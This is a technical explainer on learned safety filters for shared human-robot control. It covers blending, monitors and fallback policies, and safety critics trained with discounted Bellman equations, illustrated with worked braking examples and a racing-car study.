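# Learned safety filters for shared autonomy

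## What a safety filter does to an operator's command

A safety filter checks each command sent to a robot and changes any that would endanger the robot's future safety. In many systems the commands come from another program, but in shared autonomy they come at least partly from a human operator. A filter that acts too early or too roughly gets in the operator's way. A learned safety filter estimates what is safe using a neural network trained on experience, usually in a simulator.

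### Sharing control of a robot

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated system both influence one robot's actions, but how they divide the work varies widely. On the powered wheelchair in *CoNav Chair* (2025), automatic navigation does most of the driving and the user corrects the course with a joystick, which cut the user's share of control to roughly a quarter of what manual driving required. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), the person drives a simulated race car and the computer steps in only when the car is in danger of leaving the track or hitting a rival. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews robotic arms and rehabilitation robots that are controlled by muscle or brain signals. Those signals are noisy, so the machine has to compensate.

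One widespread way to share control is blending. At every instant the machine computes a command of its own, and the robot carries out a weighted average:

u = (1 − w) · u_operator + w · u_machine

Here w is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine does). Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation* describes the usual scheme, in which the robot predicts what the user intends and a function of the situation sets w.

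Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tried this on 18 people who steered a robot arm with a game controller. A camera on the robot's hand detected the objects on the table. The software computed its confidence that the person was heading for each object from how closely the joystick command pointed toward it and how near the hand already was. The machine's share of control rose with that confidence, up to a cap of 0.8 so that the person always kept some control. People needed less time and less joystick input than with the controller alone. But the help depends on guessing the person's goal correctly. When the researchers gave an older blending method a wrong or incomplete list of possible goals, it failed and its users became frustrated.

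Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. If a post stands straight ahead of the arm, and the operator steers left of it while the machine steers right, the average command runs the arm into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore places a filter after the blend. The software averages the two commands, then looks for joint angles that follow the result closely while limiting how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. Ten people tried the system in virtual reality and generally preferred assistance with the filter.

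Filtering without any blending is simpler: the machine contributes nothing as long as the operator's command is safe, and it doesn't need information about the operator's goal. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall gave 20 people a simulated lunar lander and an automatic partner that had no information about where they meant to fly. Left alone, the partner would have hovered. It took over when the lander came too close to an obstacle, and otherwise it could only block commands. People completed their manoeuvres significantly more often with the partner than without it. Part of the motivation was medical. Exoskeletons for retraining the legs after a spinal cord injury are so complex that physical therapists often have to help steady them, and automatic safety would free the therapists to attend to the therapy.

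*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a similar test on hardware. An operator used a humanoid robot's hands to move paper cups across a table, and steered the right hand toward an obstacle four times in a row. Each time, the filter altered the motion and the hand stayed clear of the obstacle.

Some designs fall between the two approaches. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) studies haptic shared control, in which the operator feels the safety correction as a force but keeps full authority over the robot, presumably including the authority to push through the force and crash. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average of commands from a safe controller and a learning program,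 with no human operator. The safe controller's share is close to zero in safe states and grows as risk increases.

### How a state can be lost before anything goes wrong

A filter needs a way to tell safe commands from unsafe ones, and a list of accidents to avoid is not enough. It usually starts with the state, x, which is the set of quantities needed to predict how the robot and its surroundings will develop. The action, u, is whatever the robot can change from one moment to the next. For the race car of Oh and colleagues, the action is three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. Another 133 numbers describe the car's situation, including its speed, tyre slip, distances to the track edges and the position of the nearest rival.

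The failure set contains the states that designers choose to count as failures. For the race car, these are all the states in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle, but failure need not involve a collision. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person remotely controls an arm holding an open bag of sweets, and failure means spilling them. The filter overrode a sharp upward pull on the bag but only slowed a side-to-side swing.

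A margin function g(x) assigns each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is in the failure set. Distance is the natural choice, so for the race car, g(x) is the smaller of its distances to the track's edge and to the nearest opponent.

The margin's weakness is that it describes only the present. A car approaching a wall at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 · 5) = 10 m to stop. Its margin is its distance to the wall. If the driver brakes fully with 30 m to go, the car stops 20 m short of the wall, and no other choice of pedals could have kept it further away. That 20 m is the state's safety value V(x), the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. At distance d and speed v towards the wall, this car has V = d − v²/10.

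When the car passes the 10 m mark, it can no longer avoid the wall by braking, although nothing visible happens at that point. At 8 m, its margin is still 8 m, but its safety value is −2 m because, even under full braking, it would stop 2 m past the wall's position if the wall were not there. With the brakes fully on from 8 m, the car hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

The safety value depends on speed as well as position. At 20 m/s the same car needs 40 m to stop, so at 30 m its safety value is −10 m, compared with 20 m at the lower speed.

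The states with a safety value of zero or more form the safe set, from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. In their review *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) warn against confusing this set with the states where failure has not happened yet. For example, a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no control policy can guarantee safety from outside the largest safe set.

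A safety filter has to identify nearly all of the safe states if it is to forbid no more than it must, and this is hard. Identifying just a few is easy, since a filter could keep a car safe by leaving it parked in an empty yard, but the car would be useless. Hsu and colleagues explain that the exact method, which solves a Bellman equation over a grid of states, becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. A race car has far more, so engineers use a learned approximation instead.

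They usually train a safety critic Q(x,u), which estimates the smallest margin the robot will have if it takes action u now and the safest actions afterwards. For the car at 30 m, braking at once scores 20 m, while holding speed for one more second and then braking scores 10 m. The best score over all actions is the safety value. A filter can use the critic to compare commands before the robot carries out any of them.

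### The monitor, the fallback policy and the intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into the same three components. A monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. A fallback policy is a controller designed only for safety; in a learned filter, it picks the action that the critic rates safest. An intervention rule determines what the robot does when the operator's command fails the monitor's check.

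Monitors come in two broad types. A value-based monitor looks up a number, such as the output of a safety critic. A rollout-based monitor simulates the next few seconds. It applies the proposed action once, switches to the fallback policy, and checks that the robot ends up somewhere safe without failing on the way. For the car and the wall, both types give the same result, because the rollout simulates the car continuing for one step and then braking, and the safety value already reflects the outcome.

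Hsu and colleagues state a theorem that shows how the monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule together keep the robot safe. Suppose the monitor passes an action only if the fallback policy could keep the robot safe from whatever state comes next. Suppose also that the robot starts in a state where the fallback's own action passes, and that the intervention rule always chooses an action that passes. After the first step, the fallback can still keep the robot safe from its new state, so a passing action exists in that state too, and the same holds after every later step. This doesn't depend on the operator's skill or intent, so the robot would stay safe with a novice, an expert or someone trying to crash it.

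The argument tacitly assumes that the monitor will also recognise the next state as one the fallback can handle, a premise that *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) makes explicit. An overcautious monitor may reject every available action even when the fallback could save the robot. Learned filters face a more basic difficulty because the theorem assumes a correct monitor, and a neural network is not guaranteed to be one. Oh and colleagues therefore make the theoretical guarantee for their own filter conditional on the validity of what the network has learned.

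The fallback policy may never take control, but it still affects when the filter overrides the operator, because the filter must intervene while the fallback can still keep the car safe. If the fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 m. The filter then has to intervene 20 m from the wall, although the brakes could have stopped the car in 10 m.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a filter also needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can perform, and a fallback if computing the safe action fails.

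### Override or correction

An operator feels a safety filter through its intervention rule. Cao and colleagues observe that researchers have given this rule relatively little attention. Most filters either pass the operator's command through unchanged or replace it with a different one.

The last-resort filter leaves the operator alone until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands control to the fallback policy. The driver approaching the wall can do anything until the 10 m mark, when the filter applies the brakes fully. Engineers also call this filter least-restrictive, which is accurate in that no filter that guarantees safety could wait longer to intervene. At the edge, however, an operator who keeps pressing towards danger can lose control, regain it a moment later and lose it again, which Hsu and colleagues describe as chatter. The fallback policy also takes no account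 of what the operator was trying to do. It may brake hard and turn left when light braking during a right turn would have been enough.

This is likely to cause automation surprise, the confusion people feel when a machine acts in a way they did not expect. That confusion can undo the benefit of a system that works. Oh and colleagues give the example of lane-keeping assistants, which reduce lane departures but can bounce the car from one lane marking to the other, so some drivers lose confidence and switch them off.

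Of the actions that meet a safety condition, a closest-action filter applies the one nearest to the operator's command. If the command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The condition limits how much of the current safety value the robot may use up in a single step, so corrections begin before the robot reaches the edge of the safe region and can start small. The driver heading for the wall would feel some braking well before the 10 m mark, and the braking would get firmer as the spare distance shrank. The human-centered safety filter (HCSF) that Oh and colleagues built at Princeton with the Toyota Research Institute is of this type and uses a learned critic. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, d’Oleire Uquillas's account of the work for Princeton's AI laboratory, describes the aim as nudging "early and lightly". Such a filter interferes in situations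 where a last-resort filter would still do nothing, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether operators accept this.

### The conditions a filter is built for

Any claim that a filter keeps a robot safe holds only under certain conditions. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the full set of stated conditions under which the system must work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions may include road type, weather and time of day. Hsu and colleagues use it to answer the common complaint that safety guarantees are impossible to keep. They reply that a guarantee only specifies the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not occur.

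Oh and colleagues call the domain "a social contract" between operators, the public and policymakers. Theirs consists of the Silverstone circuit, a BMW racing car with less powerful Mazdas as opponents, ideal weather at 26 °C without wind, stability control and anti-lock brakes switched on, and tyres that never wear. It also includes assumptions about how the opponents behave. The researchers decided against training the filter for a rival bent on causing a crash, because such a rival could swerve into the car at any moment and no overtaking manoeuvre would ever count as safe. That decision is sensible for racing, but it means the filter offers no guarantee against a driver who does swerve.

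Outside the conditions it was designed for, a filter applies the same rule to incorrect safety values. Suppose the road to the wall is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 12.5 m. At 11 m from the wall, a filter designed for dry asphalt computes a safety value of +1 m and lets the driver continue, but the true value is −1.5 m.

Borquez and Fisac measured this effect in a simulator for small race cars, with an automated driving policy giving the commands. At the friction level the filter was designed for, the unfiltered policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps, and none of the filtered versions crashed. They then cut the friction by more than 40 percent without updating the filter. The unfiltered policy crashed on every lap. With a filter set to interfere little, the policy crashed in 10 of 60 laps. With one set to keep a larger margin, it completed all 60, although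 the filter's guarantee no longer applied.

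## How the safety critic is trained

The safety value has a short formula for a car braking in a straight line towards a wall, but not for a race car in traffic. For the race car, engineers train a neural network until its output roughly satisfies an equation that every correct safety value must satisfy.

### The safety Bellman equation

The smallest margin a robot will ever have is either the margin it has now or the smallest one it will have from the next step onwards. Write f(x,u) for the state that follows x when the robot takes action u. If the robot always picks the best action available, then

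V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

This is the safety Bellman equation. Like other Bellman equations, it defines a state's value in terms of the next state's value. When the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, its margin is 30 m. After one second of full braking at 5 m/s², it is 22.5 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. It needs another 2.5 m to stop, so the safety value of this next state is 20 m. The car's current safety value is the smaller of 30 m and 20 m, which is 20 m.

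A filter has to score individual commands, so it uses a version of the equation with the action included:

Q(x,u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(f(x,u), u′) }

Here, u is the command being evaluated and u′ is the action one step later. The equation assumes the safest possible actions from u′ onward, so there is no need to predict what the operator will do next. This is useful when the operator is unfamiliar.

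Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. A sum is a poor measure of safety because good moments can offset a bad one. Suppose a car has margins of 20, 20, 20 and −1 m on one drive, and 5 m at all four steps on another. The sums are 59 and 20, so a program that maximises the sum prefers the drive that ends in a crash. Maximising the smallest margin would instead favour the safe drive, whose minimum is 5 m rather than −1 m.

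A sum can work if the designers choose the reward carefully. *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost that is zero outside the set of interest and strictly negative inside it. When the set is a failure set, the total is negative exactly when the robot cannot avoid failing. However, every safe state has the same value, zero. The car with 20 m to spare and the car with half a metre to spare would both get zero, so a closest-action filter, which limits how much of the safety value one step may use up, could not measure how much closer a step brings the car to failure.

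### From grids to reinforcement learning

Control theorists solved the continuous-time form of the safety equation long before anyone trained a critic on it. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, is named after the type of partial differential equation it solves. It works backwards in time from the failure set to find every state from which failure is unavoidable.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft tries to keep its distance. The calculation treats the other as an opponent that tries to close the gap and can react instantly, which covers any behaviour the real second pilot might produce. Because a yes-or-no answer is awkward to compute with, the method calculates how far the aircraft stay outside the five-mile limit or come inside it. The sign of the result shows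 whether they lose separation. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) credits Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin with the proof that this works. Engineers have since applied the method to automatic landing and aerial refuelling.

The standard solution divides each state variable into intervals and stores one value for every cell of the resulting grid, so each extra variable multiplies the number of cells. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, slightly below the usual figure of six.

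Faster hardware now lets a small robot recompute its safe set while it moves, if the problem is below that limit. Computing a safe set used to take minutes or hours, so robots looked values up in a precomputed table. Weekly and Bayen solve a three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second on one workstation graphics card. Their four-variable problem, with 31 grid points per variable, has about 920,000 cells and takes 16 milliseconds to solve. The same resolution would need about 890 million cells for six variables and more than 10²⁹ for twenty.

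Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the grid with reinforcement learning. Their neural network learns from the states that the robot visits in simulation and interpolates between them, so it doesn't have to store a value for each cell. They checked the results against exact solutions where those existed, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Unlike a grid calculation, which converges on the right answer as the grid gets finer, the network isn't guaranteed to converge on it.

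### Why the equation needs a discount factor

The safety Bellman equation has wrong solutions as well as the right one. This is a serious problem in learning, which starts from a network with random weights, but matters little on a grid, where the calculation starts from the margin function. Suppose a critic outputs −100 m for every state and action, and the margin g(x) is never that low. The smaller of g(x) and −100 is always −100, so this critic satisfies the equation, but it would reject every command. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) warns of training that settles too early on a constant solution of this kind.

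Fisac and colleagues removed the defect with a discount factor λ, a constant slightly below 1, building on earlier work by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. The discounted equation is

V(x) = (1 − λ) · g(x) + λ · min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

A constant no longer solves the equation, because the first term includes the true margin at every state. The new update is also a contraction. If two guesses about the safety value differ by at most 10 m at any state, then after one update they differ by at most 10λ m. Since λ is less than 1, repeated updates make all starting guesses converge to the same answer.

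Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues interpret λ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − λ it ends at once, and only the present margin counts. An episode therefore lasts 1/(1 − λ) steps on average. The race car's critic uses λ = 0.992, which gives 125 steps, or about 4 seconds at 30 steps a second. A car at 40 m/s covers roughly 167 m in that time. Steps beyond the 125th still count, and together they carry about 37 percent of the weight if the margin keeps shrinking.

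Discounting makes the safety value too high, which overstates how safe a state is. The true safety value is the minimum margin over time, including the present, so the present margin is never smaller than it. Discounting mixes in some of the present margin, which can only raise the estimate, and each state's raised estimate then feeds into the estimate for the state before it.

The car and the wall show how much this can matter. At 10 m/s the true edge of the safe set is 10 m from the wall. With 30 steps a second and full braking, the discounted value reaches zero in a different place:

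| Discount factor λ | Average horizon | Distance at which the discounted value is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 s | 2.5 m |
| 0.992 | 4.2 s | 8.5 m |
| 0.999 | 33 s | 9.8 m |

A last-resort filter that relied on the middle row would start braking 8.5 m from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at almost 4 m/s. The same calculation isn't possible for the race car because its true safety value is unknown.

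Discounting makes the critic too optimistic only when the task is pure avoidance. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues study robots that must also reach a goal. In that setting, discounting makes the critic too cautious, because an episode that ends before the robot reaches the goal counts as a failure.

A common remedy is to start with heavy discounting and move λ towards 1 as training goes on. But the contraction weakens as λ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this forces designers to trade accuracy against stability. (The λ in the title is not the discount factor.) Several recent proposals try to avoid this trade-off. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) changes the equation so that discounting does not move the boundary of the set. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable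 Safety-Critical Control* (2026) removes the need for a discount by training over a limited span of time. The older method is still in use. *CrossSafe* (2026), on safety filters that work across different robots, starts from the same Bellman equation and describes the same kind of training.

### Critics that predict the probability of failure

Other researchers use the term "safety critic" for a different number. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic to estimate the probability that the robot will fail. Its input from the designer is a label I(x), which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and its equation is

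Q_fail(x,u) = I(x) + (1 − I(x)) · λ · expected value of Q_fail(x′,u′)

where x′ is the next state and u′ the action taken there. A failed state scores 1. Any other state scores slightly less than the average of what follows it. The robot may only take actions whose score stays below a chosen threshold. They tested this on simulated navigation, a walking robot and a robot hand, with a learning program choosing the actions in every case.

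*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses such a critic to switch between two policies. One pursues the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of the next action exceeds the threshold, much as in the last-resort filter. The critic learns first from recorded failures, some of which people can stage on purpose, so the robot has to cause fewer of its own. In experiments where a program again gave the commands, the method traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

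A safety margin and a probability of failure carry different information, besides the fact that a high margin is good and a high probability of failure is bad. If a competent driver is 30 m from the wall, and then 10.5 m from it, the probability of a crash is close to zero both times, while the safety value falls from 20 m to 0.5 m. A filter that corrects early and lightly depends on that change. Now suppose a patch of ice defeats one braking attempt in a hundred. A failure-probability critic can output 0.01, and people can decide whether that is acceptable. A margin critic trained against an adversarial disturbance, as in Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, computes its values as if the ice were always there.

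The probability of failure after an action also depends on who acts next. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the training data include a reckless early policy, a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore train the critic on a policy that the critic itself restrains. Dependence on later actions is awkward for shared autonomy because the person at the controls changes from day to day. The margin critic avoids this problem by assuming that the fallback policy takes over after one step.

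The failure-probability critic learns from yes-or-no labels, which are often easier to supply than measurements of how close the robot is to failure. Anyone can say whether a robot has dropped a cup, but it is much harder to put a number on how close it was to dropping it a second earlier. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels partly for this reason. The advantage disappears when the task has an obvious margin to measure, such as distance for a car on a track.

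Discounting also makes this kind of critic underestimate the risk of later failures. With a discount factor of λ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps scores 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its errors tend to be on the side of caution.

### The training loop

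To train a margin critic, a program drives the simulated robot and learns from what happens. Oh and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains two kinds of network together. The critic scores actions, and the actor chooses them. In a safety filter, the actor becomes the fallback policy. The program repeats four steps:

1. The fallback policy picks an action, with some randomness so that it keeps trying alternatives. The simulator carries the action out. The program stores the state x, the action u, the margin and the next state x′ in a replay buffer, which is a large memory of past steps.
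2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each stored step: y = (1 − λ) · g′ + λ · min{ g′, Q(x′,u′) }. The margin in the next state is g′, and u′ is the action that the fallback policy would choose there.
3. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(x,u) and y.
4. It adjusts the fallback policy towards actions that the critic scores more highly, with a small bonus for staying random.

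Suppose the car's next state has a margin of 12 m, and the critic's estimate for that state and the fallback's action there is 3 m. With λ = 0.992 the target is 0.008 · 12 + 0.992 · 3 = 3.07 m. If the critic had given the original action 5 m, the update pulls that figure down towards 3.07. (The formula that Oh and colleagues give uses the margin after the action and their pseudocode the margin before it, a difference of one thirtieth of a second.)

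The target includes the critic's own estimate, so errors in that estimate can compound. To limit this, the program computes targets with a copy of the critic that moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the original at each update. It also trains two critics, a standard safeguard against scores that drift upwards.

The fallback policy also supplies the next action in step 2. The Bellman equation uses the best possible next action, but no program can try every combination of steering, throttle and brake, so the fallback's choice is used instead. If the fallback brakes late or steers badly, the critic learns how much room those actions leave, and its score is too low. A discount factor pushes the score in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

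In this loop, the critic is slow to learn which earlier steps lead to failure. The first time the car leaves the track, only the last step before it receives a negative target. The critic learns that the step before that is dangerous in a later update, and so on back to the missed braking point, which may be a hundred steps earlier. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes one-step targets slow, and that such targets also spread the critic's early errors. Their alternative records the worst safety signal over a random stretch of many steps and relies less on the critic's own estimate. They tested it on simulated and real humanoid robots controlled by a trained walking policy. The resulting values located the edge of the safe region and estimated the safety margin more accurately than those from one-step training. However, their critic measures how safe the robot is under that walking policy,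 while a filter needs an estimate of how safe the robot could be under the best available policy.

All these methods share the drawback of needing a lot of data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that good estimates take many samples, which is a problem wherever the number of attempts is limited. A critic that needs examples of crashes to learn about them is best trained in a simulator.

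### The racing critic

Oh and colleagues trained their critic in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator. They had no equations for how its cars move, but the training loop needs only the states that the simulator returns.

The critic receives 133 numbers at every step. Of these, 112 are 28 measurements from each of the last four time steps, including speed, acceleration, engine revolutions, the slip angles of the four tyres, the distance to the track's edge in 11 directions and the recent control inputs. These give the critic some recent history, because one snapshot does not reveal everything about the car's condition. The other 21 numbers describe only the present. Twelve give the curvature of the road ahead, and six describe the nearest opponent, including its distance, its speed and whether it is braking. The critic receives no information about a second opponent just behind the nearest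 one.

The fallback policy has three outputs, each from −1 to 1, which set changes to the steering, throttle and brake rather than their positions. For example, a brake output of 1 means pressing harder as fast as the system allows. Using changes damps rapid oscillation. It also means that the critic needs to know the current pedal positions to judge an action, which is one use of the recorded control inputs.

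The margin is the smaller of the distances to the track's edge and to the nearest other car. When it turns negative, the episode ends and the simulator puts the car back on the track. An episode also ends if the car stands still for too long. Without that rule, a fallback policy could score well by parking.

Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks on a computer with a single graphics card, an RTX 4090. The networks are small, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and computation did not account for the long training time. Assetto Corsa runs only in real time, so at 30 steps a second, 12.8 million steps take about five days of driving. Oh and colleagues report that most of the three weeks went into getting the car into situations worth learning from.

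### Putting the car in danger on purpose

After every reset, the car is stationary on the recommended line, pointing straight down the track. Training from these starts would give the critic many safe, low-speed states and few in which a filter has to act. Oh and colleagues therefore add two phases before each training episode.

The first is a warm-up of up to 25 seconds, in which a separate driving policy gets the car up to speed. In 60 percent of episodes, that policy is one trained to overtake. In the rest, it is one trained to drive fast laps, which ignores other cars. Both learned from ordinary rewards added up over time. The fast-lap policy, for instance, earned more for speed and less for straying from the recommended line.

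The warm-up can end early, at a difficult moment. If an opponent is within a distance the program picks at random between 6 and 36 m, the warm-up has a 25 percent chance of ending. In 40 percent of episodes, heavy braking at speeds above 40 m/s can also end it. Such braking tends to happen just before a sharp corner, when the car still has most of its speed.

These warm-up policies drive well, which limits their use. They rarely get into trouble. So a second phase, initialization, deliberately drives badly, in one of three ways:

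- Adversarial initialization, in 30 percent of episodes, picks the action that the critic scores as most dangerous.
- Random initialization, in another 30 percent, picks actions blindly.
- Mixed initialization, in the remaining 40 percent, switches between the two at random from step to step.

Whenever the critic's score for the chosen action falls below 2, the phase has a 20 percent chance of ending at that step. The car takes about five such steps on average before training begins, but the number varies a lot, so some episodes start with a mild problem and others with one that may already be beyond rescue. Training requires both kinds because the critic has to learn the boundary between them. Once the phase ends, the fallback policy drives, tries to save the car, and fills the replay buffer.

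The random variant may find dangerous actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. The adversarial variant misses these because it uses the critic's scores to choose actions, so it finds only the dangers that the critic already scores as dangerous.

With a probability of 40 percent, the program also engages a full-throttle mode, which applies maximum throttle, releases the brake, and leaves only the steering free. Oh et al. added this mode because people often miss the braking point before a corner and keep accelerating. The warm-up policies drive well, so without this mode the critic would rarely get examples of a car approaching a hairpin at full speed.

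A filter for people differs most from a filter for a program in the range of states its critic must judge accurately. An automated driver repeats itself, so a critic that is accurate near the driver's usual path may be good enough. The filter in the racing study had to serve people with widely different driving backgrounds, but it was trained without human drivers. A novice can take the car into a state that no competent policy would reach, and a network's output for states unlike its training data is close to a guess. If the guess is too high, the filter lets an unsafe command through.

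The two phases widen the range of states far more than the range of actions. The program starts recording only after the bad driving ends, so the actions in the buffer come from the fallback policy, which is designed to keep the car safe. The critic's scores for rash commands in dangerous states therefore depend on the randomness in that policy and on the network's ability to generalise. The filter relies on those scores when a driver at the limit keeps a foot on the throttle.

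## Finding the closest safe action

Training is over by the time a person drives, so the filter only has to get scores from the critic. The racing filter runs 30 times a second, which leaves it only about 33 milliseconds to read the driver's command and choose the car's action.

### Two versions of the last-resort filter

Write u_human for the operator's command and π_safe(x) for the action that the fallback policy picks in state x. The simplest last-resort filter checks only the current state:

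u = u_human if V(x) > 0, otherwise u = π_safe(x)

Oh and colleagues used this version as the conventional filter in their racing study. It doesn't check the driver's command, so it allows even full throttle towards the wall as long as the safety value is positive. That does little harm if the robot can't move far in one step. But if the car is barely inside the safe set at 10 m/s and the driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the safety value drops by 0.47 m in a thirtieth of a second. The filter then brakes fully, but half a metre too late, and the car hits the wall at about 2 m/s. Designers can avoid this by making the filter step in at a small positive safety value instead of zero, though the buffer has to grow with speed.

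The other version checks the state that the command would lead to:

u = u_human if V(f(x, u_human)) ≥ 0, otherwise u = π_safe(x)

Oh and colleagues define the last-resort filter this way in their 2026 work on disturbances. The filter catches a bad command before the robot carries it out, but it needs a prediction of the next state. With a critic, the filter can instead check whether Q(x, u_human) is at least zero, which gives the same answer inside the safe set. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to automated policies that work from camera images, replacing zero with a small positive number ε to absorb errors in the critic.

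### The closest-action filter

The closest-action filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_human‖² over all actions u, subject to Q(x,u) ≥ γ · V(x)

The expression ‖u − u_human‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two actions across all controls. The retention factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the fraction of the current safety value that must remain after the step.

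The car shows what the condition does. It is 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and its safety value is 20 m. Let the steps last one second, and let u be the acceleration towards the wall, so that full braking is −5 m/s². After one step the car is 20 − 0.5u metres from the wall and moving at 10 + u. Its safety value is then

Q(u) = (20 − 0.5u) − (10 + u)²/10 = 10 − 2.5u − 0.1u²

This reproduces the earlier scores of 20 m for full braking and 10 m for holding speed. Suppose the driver asks for +2 m/s², which scores 4.6 m. With γ = 0, the action must score at least zero, so the command passes. With γ = 0.3, it must score at least 6 m, so the filter reduces the acceleration to about +1.5 m/s². With γ = 0.7, it must score at least 14 m. Neither accelerating nor coasting scores that high, so the filter brakes at about 1.7 m/s², roughly a third of maximum braking.

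### Why the condition needs no model of the robot

Control engineers were filtering commands with a condition of this kind before anyone trained a critic for it. A discrete-time control barrier function is a function h(x) that is negative throughout the failure set, and for which every state with h(x) ≥ 0 offers at least one action that satisfies

h(f(x,u)) ≥ γ · h(x)

Textbooks often write the same condition as a limit on how much h can fall in one step, which is at most a fraction α = 1 − γ of its current value. If h starts at zero or above and the robot always respects this limit, h can approach zero but never become negative.

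The safety value is such a function, which gives the condition V(f(x,u)) ≥ γ · V(x). Checking this condition requires f, the rule that gives the next state, but the racing researchers had no equations for it.

The critic avoids this problem. By definition, Q(x,u) is the smaller of the present margin g(x) and the safety value of the next state. Inside the safe set, g(x) ≥ V(x) ≥ γ · V(x), so Q(x,u) is at least γ · V(x) exactly when the next state's safety value is. The condition Q(x,u) ≥ γ · V(x) therefore accepts the same actions as the barrier condition, and a filter can check it by running the critic once, without knowing f. As far as Oh and colleagues know, theirs was the first barrier filter that could be built and run without a model of the robot.

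Skipping the prediction also saves time when a learned model of the robot is available. Nakamura and colleagues had one for a robot arm, a 19-million-parameter network that predicts what the cameras will register next. Using it to predict each candidate action's outcome before scoring it took 41 milliseconds for ten candidates and 115 milliseconds for thirty. With fifty candidates, their graphics card ran out of its 48 gigabytes of memory. Scoring actions directly with the critic took about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 candidates.

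The price is that the critic must be accurate about every action the filter compares, including the rash ones that its training seldom covered.

### When an allowed action exists

With an exact critic, the filter always has at least one permitted action inside the safe set. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest score, and that score is V(x). Inside the safe set, V(x) is zero or more, so V(x) ≥ γ · V(x) and the fallback's action meets the condition.

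Any other action that meets the condition leads to a state with a safety value of at least γ · V(x), which is zero or more, so the robot stays in the safe set. The same argument applies at each later step, as in the general theorem on safety filters.

The filter does not have to make the car keep a fixed share of its reserve. Oh and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that it can use any rule β(V) that is zero at V = 0, increases with V and never exceeds V. For example, β(V) = V/(1 + V/10) would make the car keep 91 percent of a 1 m reserve, but only a third of a 20 m reserve. The filter would then restrict a driver less in open space than near the edge.

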